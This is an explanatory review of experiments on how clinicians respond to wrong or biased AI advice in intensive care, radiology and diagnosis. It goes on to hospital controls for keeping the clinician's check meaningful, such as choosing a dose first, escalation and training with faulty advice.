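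The researchers, not a model, wrote the advice. They made it unsafe in two of each doctor's six cases by recommending far too much or too little of one or both treatments. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase vasopressors for a patient with leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The doctors believed that the software had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on current patients.

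The doctors would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. When they asked for senior help, the senior colleague would probably have stopped the unsafe dose too, and counting those cases raises the 83% to 92%. About six unsafe recommendations would still have gone through. In their summary, Festor and colleagues compare the 92% with the 29% for safe recommendations, but only the 92% includes requests for help, so the two figures are not comparable. Doctors also asked for help after 36% of the safe recommendations, and they had wanted it in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, so they were probably often unsure about the patient rather than suspicious of the software.

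Doctors can also be influenced by a dose they reject. After unsafe advice, the doctors changed their own vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. In a 70 kg patient receiving 7 micrograms a minute, an increase of 0.08 would raise the dose by 80%. The unsafe doses were much further from the doctors' first choices, so even a slight shift towards them could change a prescription substantially. The doctors who changed their doses most tended to be the ones who asked for help.

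In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Of the 38 doctors, 36 kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had decided to stop the unsafe doses but accepted them after the nurse pressed them. With so few doctors, the true rate of such reversals could be anywhere from below 1% to about 18%. The result is also weak evidence of how often nurses catch errors, because this nurse followed a script instead of using clinical judgement. It does show that a colleague, who can provide an extra check, can also weaken an existing one.

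These figures describe how well doctors catch extreme doses. They cannot show whether explanations helped, because every doctor saw all four explanations every time.

### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore glasses that tracked their gaze, and the data were usable for 19 of the 38. Nagendran and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The screen with the advice drew an average of 962 fixations in unsafe cases and 704 in safe ones, which is some indirect evidence that the doctors noticed something unusual.

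Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones. This 25% difference was not statistically significant, and Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few doctors to detect a difference. Their result is therefore compatible with either no extra attention to the explanations or a useful increase.

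Festor and colleagues found that doctors did not look at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The researchers interpreted this as a lack of interest in working out what was wrong. But the doctors had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, so a recommendation many times higher could have looked wrong to them without further investigation.

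The design gave the doctors little reason to examine the explanations anyway. For each patient, the researchers used the same explanations for the safe and unsafe doses so that they would not need several more groups of doctors. A doctor might have noticed that an explanation did not fit the dose, but could not have found faulty reasoning that appeared only with the unsafe dose.

After the experiment, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at an average of 3.2 out of 4, but these ratings had no relation to how much they had looked at the explanations. A hospital therefore can't learn whether its doctors use explanations by asking if they find them useful, because the answers reflect whether the doctors like them.

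### If one recommendation in a hundred is unsafe

A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, which is more than any hospital would accept. When unsafe advice is rarer, a recommendation that doctors stop is less likely to be unsafe. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and that doctors respond as they did in the simulation. They would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or about 8, and miss 2. They would also stop 29% of the 990 safe ones, or about 287.

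If u is the share of recommendations that are unsafe, the share of stops that are justified is

0.83u ÷ (0.83u + 0.29(1 − u))

| Unsafe share | Justified stops per 1,000 | Misses | Stops of safe advice | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3, as in the simulation | 277 | 57 | 193 | 59% |
| 1 in 10 | 83 | 17 | 261 | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 2 | 287 | 3% |

One in 100 is a reasonable order of magnitude for the rate of hazardous recommendations. The retrained AI Clinician made one at about 2% of the data points, by the four definitions that Festor, Jia and colleagues used in 2022.

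Stopping safe advice may do no harm, because the patient then gets the dose the doctor would have chosen without the software. "Safe" meant only that a dose was not extreme, and a doctor may have had good reasons to prefer another. But if the model's doses are better on average, patients lose that benefit each time a doctor stops one. A doctor who stops 295 recommendations and is right to worry about 8 of them may also grow tired of stopping them.

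By the same arithmetic, a good explanation could change more decisions about safe advice than about unsafe advice. Suppose it raised the share of unsafe doses that doctors catch from 83% to 90% and reduced the share of safe doses they stop from 29% to 20%. Per 1,000 recommendations, doctors would catch less than one more unsafe dose but accept 89 more safe ones. The extra catch could still matter more, since a single wrong vasopressor dose can kill.

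The simulation's rates may not carry over to a ward, because several features of the experiment probably made errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and a borderline dose would be harder to recognise. The doctors had no time pressure and took about five and a half minutes per case. They had to choose their own dose first, and were then asked directly whether they would stop the software's dose. On a ward, a doctor might see 99 sensible recommendations before a bad one, and by then checking may well have become a formality. Doctors would probably stop safe advice less often too, because they would be checking less carefully.

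Some differences work the other way. A real doctor can examine a living patient, watch how the blood pressure responds and talk to a nurse who knows the patient. The doctors in the simulation also knew that no one would be hurt.

Clinicians can catch a much smaller share of errors when the errors are harder to see. A tenfold dose is obvious to an intensive care doctor, but a mammogram placed in the wrong category can look plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with advice that they believed came from a new AI product. When the advice was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers.

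### Advice with and without a chart of inputs

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers need to compare advice that includes one with similar advice that doesn't. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes such a comparison, by the same research group. Each of 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for 16 patients on a computer. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, the doses that other doctors had chosen, the software's dose, or the software's dose with a chart of the inputs that most influenced it.

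The software's advice changed vasopressor doses by an average of 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute, with or without the chart. It changed fluid doses by an average of 90 mL an hour without the chart and 85 with it. The doctors who found the chart most useful did not follow the advice more closely than the others. Perhaps seeing the recommended dose alone had already led doctors to change their prescriptions as much as they were willing to. Some may also have distrusted the chart, since several commented that the inputs it listed made no physiological sense.

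The researchers had not planted any errors, and nobody knew the right doses, so the experiment could measure how far doctors were persuaded but not whether their prescribing was safe. It offers mild reassurance that a simple chart does not make doctors more compliant. But a chart that does not change what doctors prescribe also cannot protect patients from wrong doses.

### Heatmaps that should have given the error away

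*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest experiment with deliberately wrong advice. In an online survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing failure. They saw two cases without a model and six with a model's ratings, three from an ordinary model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the participants also saw a heatmap, a form of saliency map, of the chest X-ray.

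In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, with a heatmap that highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. This is close to an ideal test of whether an explanation works as a safeguard, because the explanation exposed the fault. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the fault and disregard the predictions.

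| Advice | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Without advice, participants were right 73% of the time. Biased advice reduced their accuracy to about 62%, mostly because they diagnosed conditions that the patients did not have. When a heatmap accompanied the biased advice, accuracy was about 64%. The confidence interval for that improvement runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps may have prevented more than half of the drop or none of it, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave participants less accurate than they were without advice.

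To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to know that it shows which parts of the image influenced the prediction, not where the disease is, and then conclude from a highlighted bone that the prediction is worthless, even though the patient may still have pneumonia. This is hard for someone who has seen few such maps, and most participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34. Because the study was an online survey, they also had no patient or colleagues present who might have raised doubts. Radiologists might have done better, but in many hospitals they don't decide on treatment at the bedside.

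A smaller experiment found the same pattern with ordinary advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) summarises a comparison in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

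### Reasons and citations from language models

A language model can explain its reasons in sentences, which doctors can compare with their own reasoning more easily than they can a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from images and a short description. One group worked without the model. The others saw real output from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

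Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the short format. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice do not support this very well. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the short format. When they saw a list of five diagnoses and the first was wrong, they followed it 63% to 80% of the time. The step-by-step format was therefore safer than the list but no better than the short format, which gave almost no explanation.

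The step-by-step format's advantage over the short format seems to have come from cases where the model's advice was correct. The model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not, and radiologists followed correct advice slightly more often in the step-by-step format. That format still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness. However, the format made no significant difference in cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Spitzer and colleagues point out that restricting the analysis to these cases also removes those in which the format mattered most.

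A language model can also support its answer with citations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% of the time with one.

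A citation can support a statement that is true in general but wrong for the patient. For example, a guideline may recommend norepinephrine for septic shock, but this patient's low blood pressure comes from bleeding. A doctor who checks the citation will find that it is genuine, and may not check whether it applies to the patient.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of when citations help overall. Suppose the model is right and the physician wrong in A cases, and the model is wrong and the physician right in B cases. A supporting citation adds 0.43A correct answers and loses 0.57B, so it helps only if A is more than about 1.3 times B. This assumes that the citations caused the difference. They may not have, because the answers with and without support came from different questions, and the physicians may have been less sure of themselves on some questions than on others.

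When a doctor's diagnosis matches wrong advice, the advice may not have caused the mistake, because the doctor might have made it alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested this in 260 spoken consultations between 13 family doctors and simulated patients. In some, an assistant displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons. In the others, it produced suggestions that the doctors never saw. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56% of cases with the suggestion visible and 39% with it hidden. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most about 17 percentage points, and that difference was not statistically significant. Showing the suggestions did raise the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's top three diagnoses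 was correct, from 62% to 75%. Staff of the company that makes the assistant took part in the research.

Training may not be enough to protect clinicians from wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received a language model's suggestions with errors deliberately inserted still reasoned less accurately than those who received the unmodified suggestions. Because all of them were trained, the trial cannot show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

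### Sending the reader back to the image

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tested a different kind of explanation. Their 56 participants, almost half of them medical students, judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung. The software's advice was wrong for six. Half the participants could open an evidence card, which told them where to look and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the lower edge of the lung. The card contained no heatmap, confidence score or further diagnosis, so participants had to look back at the X-ray to use it.

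| When the advice was wrong | Without card | With card |
|---|---|---|
| Switches of gaze between advice and X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Seconds spent looking at the X-ray | 4.26 | 5.12 |
| Followed the advice without a recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Rejected the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The cards were associated with more switching between the advice and the evidence, and the difference was larger when the advice was wrong than when it was right. A verifiable explanation should prompt this kind of comparison, but more switching can also mean that a reader is confused. It is unclear whether the cards improved diagnosis. Each group made 168 decisions with wrong advice, and the group with cards rejected about nine more of the wrong recommendations. Han and colleagues do not treat this as evidence of better diagnosis, which they had not designed the experiment to test.

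Even with the cards, participants accepted 43.5% of the wrong advice. The question had only two answers, so random guessing would have led them to accept about half. Some participants would have made the same errors without advice, but the experiment had no unaided group to show how many. The correct answers came from the labels of a public image collection, not from a new expert diagnosis, so some of the "wrong" advice may have been right.

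A display that sends the doctor back to the evidence might work better for vasopressors than for chest images, because comparing two pump rates doesn't take the skill needed to recognise fluid around a lung, even when the reader looks in the right place. None of these experiments tested such a display for vasopressors.

Explanations of any kind also depend on a recommendation, so they can't give clinicians a reason to look again when software fails to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme looked at mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. On cancers that the software had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it.

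### Other reasons to show explanations

The evidence that explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice is weak and mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study that varied whether the advice was correct and found that explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found that explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. In some studies, though, explanations led clinicians to accept more incorrect advice.

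Heatmaps that don help clinicians catch wrong recommendations can still help developers audit a model. Developers can find a fault by noticing that heatmaps highlight the same bone in hundreds of patients over 80, while a clinician who sees only one of those heatmaps may dismiss it.

Explanations could also help doctors learn. A doctor who has seen many of them might discover that the model gives too much weight to lactate in patients with liver disease, and then check its advice more carefully in those patients. This is plausible, but none of the experiments followed doctors long enough to observe it. Doctors could also learn something false from explanations that misstate how the model works.

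Probably the strongest argument for showing explanations at the bedside is that they could help doctors decide which recommendations to check. No doctor can thoroughly investigate 1,000 recommendations to find 10 unsafe ones. An explanation that made the suspicious ones stand out would help, even if the doctor ignored all the others. The evidence cards give this idea some support, since the extra switching was greatest when the advice was wrong. However, every participant received the wrong advice on the same six X-rays, so they may just have found those images harder.

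The main argument against explanations is that people may take their presence alone as a sign of quality. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor. In another experiment they cite, on choosing antidepressants, explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations. Explanations also take time to read, and a hospital that counts them as a safeguard may see less need for an automatic limit on dose changes.

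For a sudden change in vasopressor dose, the arguments against relying on explanations are stronger than the arguments for it. A hospital can reasonably show explanations for learning, audit or selective checking, but it has no good evidence that they will help doctors stop a larger share of wrong doses.

### What the experiments can tell apart

The results look contradictory partly because the experiments tested different things. An experiment can show that explanations help clinicians catch errors only if it includes some wrong advice, a comparison condition without explanations, and explanations that could reveal the errors.

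| Source | Wrong advice? | Comparison without explanations? | Could the explanation reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Yes | No | Hardly, since safe and unsafe doses had the same one |
| *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* | Unknown, as no dose was known to be right | Yes | Unknown |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, to someone who understood the heatmap |
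| Spitzer and colleagues | Yes | Nearly, as the short format sometimes gave a reason | Sometimes |
| Han and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, by leading back to the X-ray |

Some favourable results come from studies that included no wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice to keep the experiment short. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people follow it more often will improve their accuracy, including an explanation that would mislead them if the advice were wrong.

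An experiment also has to report how often doctors reject correct advice. In the London simulation, doctors stopped unsafe recommendations 54 percentage points more often than safe ones. If an explanation raised both rates by ten points, doctors would catch more unsafe doses, but the gap would still be 54 points. They would be more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad, and a warning label might have the same effect.

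Researchers can also test whether doctors read an explanation or only notice that there is one, by giving one group the real explanation and another group a nonsensical one with the same recommended dose. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes how to make the nonsensical version by shuffling the inputs and their supposed contributions so that they no longer match. If both groups accept the advice equally often, the explanation's content is not affecting whether they accept it.

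A convincing test for vasopressors would need to combine these comparisons and be large. Suppose explanations raise the share of unsafe doses that doctors stop from 83% to 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 370 unsafe cases with explanations and 370 without. The London simulation had 76 unsafe cases in total. At two unsafe cases per doctor, the larger experiment would need about 370 intensive care doctors, and somewhat more if the same doctors tend to miss both.

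## Organising the work so that the clinician's check is a real one

A hospital that cannot rely on explanations of a model's advice can still change how staff use that advice. It can decide when the doctor sees the advice, what the doctor has to record, who else reviews the decision, and how staff practise handling wrong advice. All of these controls take staff time, and the time each one takes matters almost as much as its effect.

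### How far experience protects

The simplest control would be to let only experienced clinicians use the software. Two experiments in breast imaging suggest how much this would achieve. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with advice that was sometimes wrong and assigned each one a category. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented cases each, with an estimate of cancer risk that was wrong about half the time, and asked them to choose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

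| Readers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82% | 46% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | 77% | 45% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | 91% | 89% |

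Wrong advice lowered the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists by 60 percentage points and that of very experienced ones by 36. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the advice was wrong. The advanced residents were hardly affected, although they had less experience than a senior radiologist.

The difference probably comes from the task. The residents read a written description of each scan, so they did not have to find or judge anything in an image. The wrong estimates also differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. Anyone who knows the vocabulary can see that a low risk of cancer contradicts a description of a suspicious mass. The experiment had only ten residents in each group and no cases without advice for comparison, so it is weak evidence of how well senior doctors resist errors in real images.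 *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies, which do not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

The early-stage residents were less confident in the software's wrong estimates than in its correct ones, with median ratings of 3 and 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. Yet in the cases with cancer, the share who chose the right next step fell from 92% to 48% when the estimate was wrong. Junior doctors can apparently doubt the advice and still follow it, perhaps because they have no better idea. This is a problem for hospitals because the doctor alone on a ward at night is often a junior one.

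### Choosing a dose before seeing the model's

Most decision support shows its advice first, and the doctor then accepts or changes it. Jia and colleagues reversed the order for their sepsis model, so the doctor chooses first.

They wanted this order more for research than for protection, so that a later pilot study or clinical trial could show how the model changes doctors' behaviour, including through automation bias, and whether it improves outcomes such as in-hospital mortality. They also thought it would help ensure that an accountable doctor makes the final decision.

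The doctor's first choice is valuable to researchers because it gives them a baseline. Suppose a patient is receiving 7 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute. The doctor would raise the rate to 10, the model recommends 55, and the doctor finally orders 19. A simple measure of the advice's influence is

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

The doctor first chose a dose of 10, then saw the model recommend 55 and settled on 19. The doctor therefore moved a fifth of the way towards the recommendation, since (19 − 10) ÷ (55 − 10) = 0.2. If the doctor had seen the recommendation first, the record would contain only the 55 and the 19. The doctor would then appear to have firmly resisted a bad recommendation, even though it had nearly doubled the dose.

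Choosing first may also protect patients. People tend to stay close to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring, and a doctor who has already settled on 10 has a different anchor from one who starts at 55. Choosing first also requires the doctor to look at the patient's condition before seeing the software's recommendation. If the doctor enters 55 by mistake and the model recommends 8, the gap also gives the doctor a reason to check the entry.

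Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders in *Who Goes First?*, with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who recorded provisional findings first agreed less often with the software, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. Recording findings first made the radiologists more independent, but apparently no better at telling good advice from bad, and possibly more stubborn. The study was small and its patients were animals, but it is still a reason not to assume that a doctor who resists advice more often is checking it better.

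Whether the extra step is worth the time depends on the task. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma in which clinicians gain little from the software if they form an independent opinion every time, but accept its advice blindly if they don't. The problem is most serious in mammography, where forming an opinion is nearly all of the work. It is less serious for vasopressors, because the doctor has to assess the patient anyway and only the typing is extra. If a unit has 20 patients on vasopressors, the model recommends a dose every four hours, and entering a first choice takes ten seconds, the typing takes the unit's doctors a total of 20 minutes a day. Fogliato and colleagues found that choosing first did not lengthen the task. In an emergency, though, the doctor should be free to treat the patient first and fill in the record later.

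Choosing a dose before seeing the model's advice can also become a formality. If the software requires a number first, a hurried doctor may enter the current dose just to see the advice. A hospital could detect this by counting how often the first choice matches the current dose and the final order then matches the model's recommendation. Choosing first also doesn't help when the doctor and the model make the same mistake, for example because both relied on a lactate result from another patient.

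Jia and colleagues thought that once evaluation had built up confidence and trust in the model, it would be appropriate to let clinicians stop choosing first and use it like any other advisory system. But trust also makes people stop checking, so the plan would remove the control when doctors are most likely to need it. The evaluation's results might also no longer hold, because it would have measured doctors who chose first.

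A hospital could instead keep the first choice for a random tenth of the recommendations. In the example above, this would take two minutes a day. Doing so would protect few patients directly, but the hospital would notice if the model began to influence its doctors more.

### Prompts that force a pause

Asking for a first choice is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt a quick decision to make people think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three of them with ordinary explanations. Participants either decided before they saw the advice, had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked. The 199 participants were members of the public who chose ingredients to replace in meals.

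The forcing designs reduced the acceptance of wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and hospital staff are likely to press for the removal of a prompt they dislike. The benefit was also greater for people who like effortful thinking, so a prompt may do little for a doctor who is inclined to click through it. In addition, the participants were swapping ingredients, which is very different from treating septic shock.

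Expectations should also be modest because, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, measures aimed only at correcting biases in diagnosis have had inconsistent results, and gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biases do. A message such as "Have you considered other causes of low blood pressure?" can remind a doctor of something the doctor already knows, but it would probably have done little for an early-stage resident who could not tell which next step was right.

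A 30-second pause before each of a unit's 120 daily recommendations would take an hour a day. Limiting the pause to the six largest dose changes each day would reduce that to three minutes, and doctors might still notice the pause after a month.

### Giving a reason

A hospital can also require the doctor to record a reason for following or rejecting the advice. This makes it slightly harder to decide carelessly, and harder still if the doctor knows that colleagues may read the reason.

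There is good evidence from antibiotic prescribing that asking for a written reason can change what doctors do. In a trial in 47 primary care practices in the United States, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) had some clinicians type a justification into the patient's record whenever they prescribed an antibiotic for an infection that seldom needs one. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 7 percentage points more than in practices without the measure. That trial had the advantage that everyone knew prescribing ought to fall, whereas with a vasopressor model either accepting or rejecting the advice may be the mistake.

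The rule must therefore require a reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one. If only rejections require a reason, accepting becomes the easier choice, and the rule encourages the automation bias it is supposed to prevent. At 20 seconds each, reasons for all 120 daily recommendations would take 40 minutes, compared with about 12 minutes for rejections alone if doctors rejected advice as often as they would have stopped it in the London simulation.

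The hazard is a large change in dose, so it may be better for the software to ask for a reason whenever a change exceeds a set amount, whether the doctor or the model suggested it. The doctor would then have to justify accepting the jump from 7 to 55, but not declining it.

Recorded reasons are more useful when a later reader can check them against the record, which is possible with "pressure 50 at 06:40, arterial line checked" but not with "clinical judgement". Choosing a reason from a menu is quicker than typing one, but people in a hurry tend to pick whatever is at the top. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for hospitals on European law, recommends structured procedures for overriding software to reduce automation bias, but as good practice rather than as a tested remedy.

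### A second reader or a senior colleague

A second person can catch what the first one missed, provided the same thing does not mislead both. Breast screening programmes in many European countries have two radiologists read every mammogram. Suppose, with invented figures, that software wrongly labels the images of a group of cancers as normal, and that a radiologist misses 20% of these cancers without seeing the label but 60% after seeing it. If the two readers' errors are otherwise unrelated, both will miss 4% of the cancers when neither sees the label, 12% when one does and 36% when both do.

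| Who sees the wrong label | Missed by both |
|---|---|
| Neither reader | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |
| One reader | 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% |
| Both readers | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |

Hiding the software's label from one of the two readers prevents two thirds of the cases that both readers miss, and it requires no extra readings. However, that reader loses the software's help when the label is right, and the clinic needs a way to settle disagreements, usually a third reader or a meeting.

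Reading everything twice is expensive, and the largest trial on the subject suggests that it may not always be necessary. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support, in which the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and that their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that came to light between screenings were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76.

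This is strong evidence for assigning the second reader to the highest-risk scans. It does not show that a second human reader is pointless, because only the radiologists in the AI group had the software's help. An average is also weak evidence about the cancers that the software scores as low-risk, which depend on one reader who has just seen a reassuring score. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

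No unit could have two doctors assess every vasopressor dose. The practical equivalent is escalation, in which the doctor calls a senior colleague in certain cases. If doctors wanted senior help in 40% of cases, as they did in the London simulation, a unit making 120 decisions a day would generate 48 calls. At five minutes each, these would take four hours of a consultant's time. Limiting calls to the six largest disagreements each day between the doctor's first choice and the model's dose would reduce this to half an hour.

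How the doctor asks a senior colleague for a second opinion can determine whether that opinion is independent. If the doctor asks, "The model suggests 55, is that all right?", the colleague starts from the same anchor. The doctor can instead ask, "He's on 7, his pressure is 58 and his lactate is 4. What would you give?", and share the model's figure after the colleague has answered.

Escalation rules should cover poor input as well as large doses. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* gives the example of software that reads prostate scans. If the image is poor or the output does not fit the scan, the user should pass the case to a radiologist and record why.

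The rules also have to cover what happens while a doubt is being resolved. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a study of hospital discharge paperwork, found that staff who noticed or reported a problem did not necessarily have any control over the final decision. A nurse who doubts a new vasopressor rate is in this position. If the nurse can call the doctor but must start the new rate while waiting for an answer, the patient will already be receiving the new dose when the doctor replies. A rule that the pump stays at the current rate until then gives the nurse's doubt some effect. But it needs an exception for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing, since waiting would then be dangerous too.

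### Training with wrong advice

Most training for new software covers how to operate it. Jia and colleagues suggest that the clinicians who helped design the system should train the others, because they can explain it from a user's point of view. Lawton and colleagues say developers should tell clinicians what the system is for, where it was validated, what its training data lack and what thresholds it uses. A doctor who knows that the sepsis model was trained on few patients with severe organ failure has reason to be careful about relying on its output for such a patient.

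General knowledge of AI is not enough to protect clinicians from its errors. In the randomised trial, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI were still susceptible to errors planted in a language model's output.

Practising on cases with wrong advice would address the problem more directly. A hospital could take the errors from its own hazard analysis, such as a weight recorded in pounds instead of kilograms, a dose that went out of date while the nurse was lowering the infusion rate, or a lactate result from the patient in the next bed. Each doctor would treat several simulated patients, some with faulty advice, and then immediately learn which errors they had missed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin similarly recommend testing how staff respond when the software gives incorrect advice and when it withholds a recommendation.

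At the pace of the London simulation, each doctor would take about 33 minutes to work through six simulated patients. A department of 40 doctors would spend 22 hours in total, compared with 800 hours for a 20-hour course. Simulators and trainers would cost extra, and the sessions would need repeating as staff change.

The sessions could also make doctors reject too much advice if a third of the recommendations in training are bad but only one in a hundred is bad on the ward. This may last until experience on the ward convinces them that the software is always right. Trainers should score how often doctors accept good advice as well as how often they catch bad advice. Repeating the test a few months later would show whether the effects of the training had lasted.

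### When skills fade

Controls that depend on a clinician's judgement work only if the clinician keeps that judgement. The most direct evidence that clinicians can lose it comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Software that marks suspicious spots on the video improves this figure. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 685 patients in which it rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly because doctors found more small adenomas. But the same review reports that after doctors had begun using such software routinely, their detection rate without it was 22.4%, compared with 28.4% before its introduction, so they found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examined.

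This drop comes from a single before-and-after study, and the software may not account for all of it, because the patients may have changed or the doctors may have been busier. The drop also doesn't mean that hospitals should do without the software. If the two results are combined very roughly, detection rises by 14 points in examinations with the software and falls by 6 points in those without it. On these figures, patients as a group would be worse off only if more than 70% of examinations took place without the software.

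Loss of skill is a greater concern when the software gives no advice in the hardest cases. If a vasopressor model withholds advice on unusual patients, the doctor has to choose their doses unaided, and may be out of practice after following the model for two years. Choosing a dose before seeing the model's gives doctors practice, which is another reason to keep doing so in at least some cases. A department can also schedule days without the software and compare its doctors' decisions on those days over time.

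### What meaningful oversight requires

A hospital can adopt all of these controls on paper and still leave the doctor unable to check anything. In a 2026 commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that involving a clinician does not by itself amount to meaningful oversight. They name four conditions, which apply to the vasopressor example as follows.

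| Condition | What the doctor needs | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | To know which patients and errors the model handles badly | The training covered only the buttons |
| Time to assess the output | A few minutes with the patient before the dose changes | One doctor covers two units at night |
| Authority to challenge it | Freedom to reject the dose without permission | Managers treat a high rate of rejection as poor performance |
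| Practical ability to intervene | A way to stop or correct the infusion at once | The order reaches the pump before anyone can recall it |

The clinician's check needs all four conditions. A consultant who knows the model well, may overrule it and can reach the pump is still not a safeguard if they have only 15 seconds to decide. Time is also the hardest condition for hospitals to provide. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in a Lancet article excerpted in HIFA's *The Lancet: Who's really in the loop?*, point out that clinicians in many poorer countries care for very large numbers of patients, so oversight that relies on an available human may not work there.

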